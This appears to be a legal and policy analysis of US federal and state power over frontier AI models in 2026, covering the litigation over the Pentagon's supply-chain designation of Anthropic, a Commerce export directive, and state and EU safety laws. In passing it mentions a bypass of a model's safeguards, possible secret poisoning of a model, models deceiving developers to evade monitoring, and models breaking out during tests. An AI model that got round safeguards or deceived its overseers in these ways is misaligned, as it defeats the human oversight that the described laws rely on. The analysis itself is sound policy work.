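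A rule for foreign customers could still delay an American launch. IEEPA refers to foreign nationals rather than people abroad, so a developer would have to exclude a Canadian living in Chicago as well as a bank in Frankfurt. Many developers do not know their users' nationality. When the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the Brennan Center called the result "chaotic". A developer might therefore prefer to hold back the whole release for 30 days, which would give the government a domestic test that it has no power to order.

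The order would also probably stand against a Chinese-owned developer that sold access to its model in the United States, because foreigners would own the property. The government has a precedent from 2024, when the Commerce Department used rules based on IEEPA to ban American sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company.

The government would have more trouble regulating free downloads. An American who downloads weights that DeepSeek has published is arguably importing informational materials, and the export-control exception would not help the government because it does not apply to imports. The order might therefore bind a foreign developer that charges for a hosted service but not one that gives its model away, even though nobody can test, recall or switch off a model once thousands of people have copies.

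The demand would probably fail against an American company that releases a model to American customers. The government would have to find a foreign interest, and it would most likely look to the developer's shareholders. Abu Dhabi has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar in Anthropic, through funds they control. Courts have read "any interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois because the charity held them for the benefit of foreigners.

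A software company does not hold its model for the benefit of foreigners in that sense. Shareholders own part of the company, which owns the model. If a small foreign shareholding were enough, IEEPA would cover nearly every large American business, and the condition Congress wrote into it would exclude almost nothing. A judge could reject the government's theory on that ground without relying on the major questions doctrine.

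### The case for a wider power

The government has a better argument, based on how AI models spread. Within hours of a model's general release, a hacker in another country can reach it through a false account or an American accomplice. If the developer publishes the weights, they are available worldwide immediately. On this view, a domestic release is in practice also a foreign one, and testing after release comes too late to address the foreign threat. Congress chose broad verbs because it could not predict future threats, and it let presidents demand information before a transaction. It has since added sections on economic espionage in cyberspace and "malicious cyber activities" to the same chapter of the U.S. Code, so foreign hacking is a normal subject for these powers.

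This is a serious policy argument, but it conflates two separate conditions in IEEPA. The president must show both that the threat comes from abroad and that a foreigner has an interest in the property he wants to control. A foreign hacker's wish to misuse a model does not give the hacker an interest in the developer's contract with an Ohio hospital. If it did, a president could require licences for American phones, encryption software or cars, because foreign criminals use those too.

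The history of IEEPA supports the narrower reading. Its predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, dealt with wartime enemies, but presidents stretched it to cover domestic matters. Franklin Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close every bank in the country. In a 1977 report that the Supreme Court quoted in the tariff case, a House committee complained that presidents had turned the old law into "something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917". Congress passed IEEPA that year to give presidents narrower powers for peacetime emergencies. It would be odd to read IEEPA as allowing the kind of domestic control that Congress was trying to end.

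The government's argument is strongest for open weights, because a developer that publishes them cannot separate American users from foreign ones. But publishing weights for free also gives the developer its strongest claim to the informational-materials exemption and its most plausible claim that the order censored it before publication. The president might have more success using export controls for such models than declaring a new emergency.

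### How soon a court could act

A developer could challenge this order far more easily than the informal request that delayed GPT-5.6, because it would have a written command, a penalty and an obvious injury, and could sue the officials in charge of enforcement. It would probably focus on arguing that the order went beyond the statute rather than on disputing the emergency. Judges have generally been reluctant to review whether an emergency exists, and the government told the justices in the tariff case that courts cannot do so. Officials could answer the statutory argument with classified evidence about the model's hacking ability, which IEEPA lets them show to the judge without showing it to the developer.

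The TikTok case shows how quickly a court can act. TikTok sued in Washington on 18 September 2020, and the judge blocked the first part of the ban on 27 September, a few hours before it was due to take effect. An AI developer with a launch date could ask for a ruling just as quickly. It would also have a good claim of irreparable injury, because IEEPA shields people who administer an order in good faith from liability, leaving the developer little hope of recovering lost sales later.

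The tariff litigation took much longer. Five small businesses sued in April 2025 and won in the trade court six weeks later, but the lower courts suspended their rulings while Trump appealed. The Supreme Court heard the case on 5 November and decided it on 20 February 2026, and importers paid the tariffs in the meantime. If courts likewise suspended their rulings against a testing order, the government could spend most of a year examining every new frontier model under an unlawful order. Developers could not then take back what the government had learned about their models, whereas importers could seek refunds.

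## Two agency actions against Anthropic: the supply-chain designation and the export-control directive

Two federal departments acted against Anthropic in 2026, apparently under statutes that need no declared emergency. In March the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which reached opposite results, and the litigation was still continuing in November. The Commerce directive lasted 18 days and ended without a court ruling.

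### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

The designation grew out of a dispute over military uses of Claude, during which Defense Secretary Hegseth also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the events in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop every limit on military use, and Anthropic dropped all except those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance laws did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another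 supplier.

Amodei publicly refused the department's terms on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and giving some agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that his department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Some agencies began cutting off access to Claude that day.

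The supporting documents came afterwards. Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who later joined the Super Intelligence Force, had been negotiating with Anthropic and also wrote the four-page memo on the risk it posed. He dated the memo 2 March, the first business day after the posts. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

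### The two statutes behind the designation

Hegseth relied on two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those that control weapons or handle intelligence. Congress wrote it for fear that hostile suppliers could plant malicious code in military computers. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It gives the head of any federal agency a similar power and covers information technology more generally.

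Under both laws, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither law sets a fine, so the sanction is lost business. But they define a supply-chain risk differently, and the outcome of the litigation depended largely on that difference.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
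| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the department can do | Exclude the supplier from contracts for national security systems | Exclude the supplier from a wider range of technology contracts |
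| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Permanently blocked, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic had to bring two cases because challenges under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. A company has 60 days to file after notice of its exclusion, as Hickey explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

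Section 3252 also bars review in any federal court if the department limits disclosure of its determination, although Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around the bar. The government eventually filed the whole record on the public docket, so it would have had difficulty arguing that the case depended on secrets.

### Why the California judge blocked the designation

Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and made the block permanent in August. She thought section 3252 dealt with covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms. Michael had argued in his memo that those terms gave the company an "operational veto" over the military. Lin disagreed, reasoning that stubborn bargaining does not make a supplier a potential enemy of the United States.

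Evidence that the government did not dispute also contradicted the memo's main technical claim, Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. According to that evidence, Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is running on military systems. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the department tests and approves it first. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could try the same thing, and that Anthropic differed from them only in its questions and public criticism.

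The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found procedural failures as well:

- Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The department could have stopped buying Claude through its normal purchasing powers.
- The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who wrote the assessment, runs research and engineering.
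- The government's reasons changed during the case and appeared only after Hegseth had announced the result. Lin thought they were a pretext.

On the First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" when he announced its punishment, and Michael's memo complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. Lin was unconvinced, because the department had accepted the same limits for two years while praising Claude. She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the designation,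 since nobody had shown that the matter was urgent.

The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the ban still had effects. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and defence contractors began reviewing whether to keep using Claude. A contractor had good reason to obey even an unlawful order, because the department could quietly give its next contract to someone else.

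Anthropic argued, as in the steel seizure case, that Trump had no power at all to order agencies to stop using its technology. Lin rejected that argument, holding that the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. But she blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it punished the company for its speech and came without due process. The ruling therefore leaves presidents considerable room to decide which software the government uses, and it expressly lets the Defense Department choose another supplier. MeriTalk reported that Lin also refused to delay her ruling for seven days, because the government had already operated under the earlier block for five months without showing irreparable harm.

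### Why the appeals court upheld it

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, three judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtained vital technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned at the May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

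Katsas and Rao ruled for the department on 25 September. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but thought a supply-chain risk under section 4713 depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude that stop the model from doing certain tasks. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would "manipulate" Claude's design to block work that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract.

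Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how much the majority deferred to the department. Hegseth's determination only had to be reasonable, and the court resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The court found two pieces of evidence sufficient: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had, the court accepted, objected that a possible military operation would violate its terms.

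The majority also rejected both constitutional claims. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its advocacy. It found no due process violation because the department had promptly explained the exclusion and then let the company contest it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. One argument for her reading is that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific words before it. But Congress's choice in 2018 to use "any person" rather than the older law's narrower "an adversary" supports Katsas's reading.

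### How strong was the military's case?

The government's best argument is that a model could refuse a request during combat and people could die as a result. This argument holds even if the developer has no remote off switch, because developers train models to refuse some requests and nobody can predict every refusal. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail. A defense secretary doesn't have to buy a model with that risk, however sincere its developer is.

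The evidence about Claude in particular was thin. The refusals Lin examined happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The military used a separate version. Anthropic's two limits on it existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Lin also noted that, although an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned one operation, Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to it.

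The department's need for a blacklist is even less clear, because it could have ended the contract. Its lawyers answered that Claude might still reach military systems inside a subcontractor's product. That concern is legitimate, but Michael never raised it in his memo, and Lin thought ordinary procurement rules already dealt with risky subcontractors.

The appeals ruling could affect other developers because they all train their models to refuse some requests. If a department thinks a refusal blocks lawful and necessary work, it can now argue that the developer's safety training is a supply-chain risk. A company that wants military contracts therefore has a reason to weaken its safeguards for that customer, even though nobody has written a rule about how strong they should be.

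### What remains in force

The two rulings are compatible as readings of statutes. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government told the appeals court the two designations were distinct actions. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252. The rulings conflict more directly on the Constitution, since Lin saw the government's actions as punishment for speech, while Katsas saw a failed negotiation. This is partly because Lin was also ruling on the orders that Trump and Hegseth posted online, which contained most of the insults and reached far beyond military purchasing.

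The Defense Department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but other agencies can use it. Steptoe notes that the department had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The department has also suggested that contractors can't use Claude on certain systems even for work outside a government contract, a restriction that may exceed its power under the 2018 Act.

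On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government had also appealed Lin's temporary order of March, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The financial damage is difficult to estimate. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. However, Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, and that Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States the day after Hegseth's announcement. Lin gave the growth little weight because most of it came after she had blocked the restrictions.

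### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, in collaboration with the government. The same day it released Fable 5, a similarly powerful model with stronger safeguards, to the public.

Within days, officials learned of a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards, according to Dean Ball's *Leviathan Waking* in Hyperdimensional. Ball, who had joined a court brief supporting Anthropic against the designation, writes that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and that it did not. He could not establish why Anthropic refused, how serious the weakness was or how clearly the officials had explained it.

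The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June required Anthropic to keep both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, unless the department approved their use. Anthropic had no way to check which customers were American, so it shut off both models for all users, including the Americans whom the directive did not mention.

Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor and that other companies' models had it too. On 30 June the department lifted the controls and Anthropic restored both models. It matters to other developers whether Anthropic had repaired the safeguard, promised closer monitoring or persuaded officials that the danger was small, because each would imply a different government standard for what is safe enough. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* had urged the department in June to publish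 the nature of the threat and the steps that would resolve it.

The government had a serious reason to move quickly. Anthropic had restricted Mythos-class models since April because of their hacking ability, and it offered Fable to the public on the basis that its safeguards held. Once somebody found a way around those safeguards, foreign hackers could have used the model within hours, and a public explanation of the problem would have helped them find the same method. The voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409 was not ready yet.

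### What the Export Control Reform Act allows

The department did not publish the directive or its legal basis. According to Just Security, it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department's main authority over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Act is permanent, and one of its stated purposes is to keep such items from people who want to disrupt critical infrastructure, which closely matches the worry about hacking.

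Most export controls appear in public lists, where a company can look up its product and the buyer's country to find out whether it needs a licence. The Commerce Department can also tell a single company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter. In August 2022 the department used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it published a general rule about six weeks later.

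The department's regulations tie these letters mainly to weapons of mass destruction and certain foreign military or intelligence uses. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would fit those categories more easily than one that is good at hacking. Just Security said the use of a private letter was not new but called this one's breadth unprecedented, because earlier letters typically named particular buyers and this one covered every foreigner in the world.

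The Act covers foreigners inside the United States through its "deemed export" rule. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule normally exempts permanent residents and refugees. The directive reportedly said "any foreign national", so read literally, it also covered permanent residents and Anthropic's foreign staff.

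A wilful violation of export controls can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. For civil violations, the department can impose a fine of $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, without proving intent. It can also ban the company from exporting. A developer with millions of users, any of whom might be foreign, would be taking a serious risk if it left the model on and tried to screen out foreign users.

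### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Act defines an export as sending an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Somebody who downloads a model's weights in Frankfurt clearly receives an item, but most of Anthropic's customers don't download the weights. When a user in Frankfurt types a question, a data centre in Virginia might run the model and send back text without the model leaving Virginia.

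For years the Commerce Department took a similar view of cloud computing. In 2009 it advised that a company selling computing power over a network was providing a service, not exporting computers, because it sent the customer no goods, software or technology. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access within the Act, which suggests its supporters thought the existing wording did not cover it. The deemed-export rule has a similar gap. It covers source code and technical know-how, and a Canadian in Chicago who asks Claude for help with a spreadsheet receives neither.

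The government could argue that the model's answers are exports. If a user abroad asks for a program that breaks into a power company and the model writes one, software has crossed the border. But that would justify controlling certain answers rather than all use of the model. The Act also lets the department control some services by Americans that support foreign weapons programmes or foreign military and intelligence services, even when no item crosses a border. A blanket ban on that basis would have to rest on the risk that some unidentified customer works for such a programme or service.

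The better reading is that ordinary use of a hosted model is not an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stretched laws about transferring technology to cover using it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* calls the directive "legally dubious" because it used export law to stop Americans from using an American model at home. The government would reply that it restricted only foreigners and that Anthropic chose to cut off everyone else. That is formally true, but officials had reportedly asked for a full withdrawal before they issued the directive.

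The department's regulations exempt software and technology that anyone can freely obtain, so an export directive could stop Anthropic from selling a well-guarded service without affecting a developer that had already put comparable weights online. The department would have to change that exemption before it could use export controls against open models.

### Why Anthropic would have struggled in court

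A doubtful reading of the Export Control Reform Act can survive in court because Congress exempted the Commerce Department's use of these powers from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The department doesn't have to take public comments before imposing a control, and a company can't ask a judge to set the control aside as arbitrary. That was one of the arguments that defeated the section 3252 designation. *Loper Bright* also gives a company less help here, because the Supreme Court based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act.

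A company can still bring two kinds of claim. The first is that the department went clearly beyond its powers, but courts rarely accept this. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing manufacturer claimed that the department had no authority to put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown the obvious overreach that such a claim requires. The hosted-model argument is stronger than Esquel's, but a judge who found the Act merely ambiguous would probably leave the directive in place.

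Anthropic could also have brought constitutional claims, and Lin's March order would have helped it argue that the government was punishing it again. Just Security notes that some people suspected this, since nobody had explained why the department singled out Anthropic's models. But the government could cite a concrete security problem in June, whereas in March it had mostly complained about the company's attitude. The government could also have answered a due process claim by citing real urgency, because the model was already public.

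Timing also gave Anthropic reason to negotiate over the directive. Lin had needed 17 days to block the designation temporarily, and the directive lasted only 18. Anthropic had also filed papers for a stock-market listing on 1 June, and a long public fight over whether foreigners could use its best models would have worried investors. The designation, by contrast, had no natural end. Anthropic could have removed it only by accepting terms it had rejected on principle, and perhaps not even then, since the government later told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the company might still have altered its models in secret.

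### Fast decisions without a published standard

Hegseth announced the designation about a day after Amodei's public refusal, and Commerce issued its directive three days after Fable's release. Both departments used existing statutes, so they did not have to wait for Congress or a declared emergency. This speed would be valuable if a model really were helping foreign hackers attack hospitals.

Neither department had a published standard for how safe a model should be. Section 3252 and section 4713 concern suppliers that might tamper with government systems, and the Export Control Reform Act concerns who receives sensitive technology. None of these laws specifies how weak a safeguard must be to fail, or includes a test that developers could run beforehand. In March the government objected that Anthropic's model might refuse too much, and in June it objected that another refused too little.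 The two objections are compatible, since a soldier and an anonymous member of the public need different safeguards, but a developer could not have worked out either requirement from the statutes.

Without a standard, unequal treatment is also hard to detect. If Anthropic was right that other models had the same weakness, the government either overreacted to Fable or ignored a danger in the others. Outsiders could not tell which, because they had neither the test nor the results.

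Just Security warned that Commerce may have only private, one-off directives to use unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. With such rules, Anthropic could have tested Fable against a known threshold before 9 June, and a judge reviewing the government's response could have asked whether the model had failed.

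## Laws that already bind developers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Three American states and the European Union have set their rules for frontier developers in public statutes, which developers can read before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year after SB 53. None of these laws requires developers to get approval before a release.

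Of the four laws, only the EU's directly requires developers to test their models, and only Illinois's requires an annual independent audit. People often call all four "testing laws", but a duty to publish a safety plan is different from a duty to follow it, have an outsider audit it, or test a model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
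| Computing used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25, as a presumption |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | No, but a voluntary code has developers send one to the regulator |
| Follow the plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Only under the code |
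| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Test models | Only if the plan promises it | Only if the plan promises it | Only if the plan promises it | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
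| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except the plan and audit | Duties 2 August 2025, fines 2 August 2026 |

### How three states arrived at nearly the same law

The three states take their training-compute threshold from Biden's 2023 order and count later fine-tuning towards the total. The main duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, together with its affiliates. A start-up that uses investors' money to train a model above the threshold, but has little revenue, therefore doesn't have to publish a safety plan.

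California and New York considered stricter rules first. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 1047's successor, SB 53, as a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

New York's legislature passed a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, replacing the whole text with one close to California's. Illinois followed in July, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's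 *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set.

### Publishing a plan and following it

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The plan must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause such harm, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects its unreleased weights.

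Under SB 53, the company decides what to put in its plan. If a developer writes that outside experts will test every new model for 30 days, and then releases one after ten days of testing, it has broken its plan and California's attorney general can sue. If the developer had written only that it "considers outside testing where appropriate", it could have released the model after ten days of testing, or with no testing, without breaking the plan. SB 53 therefore makes a company's testing promises legally binding but doesn't require it to promise any tests. A cautious lawyer will recommend the vaguer wording, for the same reason as with the White House Accord.

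This is still much stronger than the FTC's power over deceptive promises, because the attorney general only has to show that the company failed to follow its plan.

A developer can also rewrite its plan. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but the justification does not need anyone's approval. If Anthropic had put its pledge to pause into its statutory plan, California law would still have let the company drop the pledge, as long as it explained why.

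By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders took part. It may report that no outsiders took part. The law prohibits materially false statements about these risks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, and at that rate the company takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. A court could find several violations, and the embarrassment of a public lawsuit might matter more than the fine. But in all three states only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and they apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents, but the penalty sections don't cover them.

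An attorney general may also have trouble finding out that a company skipped a test. California therefore protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, but New York's RAISE Act contains no such protections.

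### New York's new office

New York's law is worded somewhat more firmly than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, while a Californian plan describes how the company "approaches" it. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will administer the law. The office can write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. This power mostly concerns information, so a rule ordering developers to run particular tests would probably exceed it.

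From 2027, New York and Illinois will also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The statement identifies only the company, its offices, its owners and its contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, but neither law lets officials reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that doesn't file can owe $1,000 a day.

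The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's law to federal securities law because the Illinois law doesn't let the state judge which models are good or bad. A company selling shares has to disclose its risks, but investors can buy the shares anyway. The comparison works less well for people who never chose the product and so never weighed its disclosed risks, such as a hospital patient whose records a model steals.

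### Incidents that developers wouldn't have to report

All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to officials, but they define the term narrowly. It covers stolen model weights and loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It covers any harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The term also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur during a test designed to provoke it.

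If a spy copied a frontier model's weights but hurt nobody, the developer would probably not have to report it under the first category. The break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models during tests in 2026 would also be hard to fit into the definition, unless a model had deceived its developer in the required way. Officials could easily receive no reports through this channel about the incidents that most alarmed the public that year.

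Illinois and New York require a developer to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. California allows 15 days from discovery. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, so the public will see only anonymised annual summaries, which start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

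### The Illinois audit

Illinois's main addition is an audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it during negotiations that industry heavily influenced. Technology lobbyists also fought the Illinois bill, but not on behalf of Anthropic or OpenAI.

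Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses most of the criticisms of the audit in the White House Accord. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who understand frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor the unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

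The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's planning and disclosure requirements and with its own plan. If the plan includes a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, the auditor should find out whether the developer ran it, but doesn't have to repeat the test or judge its quality. A developer could therefore get an excellent audit by following an undemanding plan.

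An unfavorable audit doesn't block a release, but it would give the attorney general a written account of what the company failed to do, and it could help shareholders or the FTC show that a public safety claim was false. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois prohibits the most obvious conflict of interest, a fee that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

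Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules begin in 2027 and the plan and audits follow in 2028. The public will therefore not be able to read an audit until well into 2028 at the earliest.

### California's voluntary auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that could help supply competent auditors. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria, by 1 January 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", private assessors with proven expertise in judging AI risks. According to CIO Dive, the companion bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

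The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law doesn't require any company to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit to develop or operate a model. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". SB 53 has no audit requirement that would create work for these organizations, so their first large customers may be companies that need an audit to comply with Illinois law.

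CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft would have required courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if a designated body had certified its model. Legislators removed this safe harbor. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence when someone sues over harm, but it doesn't decide the case.

### The European duty to test

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The American threshold is ten times higher, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the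 European Commission can add models below the threshold.

Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to:

- evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (red-teaming);
- assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

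The Act's introductory notes call for evaluation, particularly before a model first goes on the market. Testing is mandatory, so a developer that runs no tests breaks the law whatever its own safety plan contains. But the developer can run the tests itself, the Act sets no score the model must reach, and no official has to approve the results before release.

The details are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign it agree to look for four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and normally send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. The exceptions are broad enough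 to cause disputes, but developers that sign still promise to use outside testers or document why they didn't, which is more than any of the three states requires.

Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means. The code therefore differs from the White House Accord, which is not tied to any legal duty.

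The code also requires developers to report events that the American laws don't cover. A signer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach connected with its model, including theft of the model's weights, even if nobody is hurt.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

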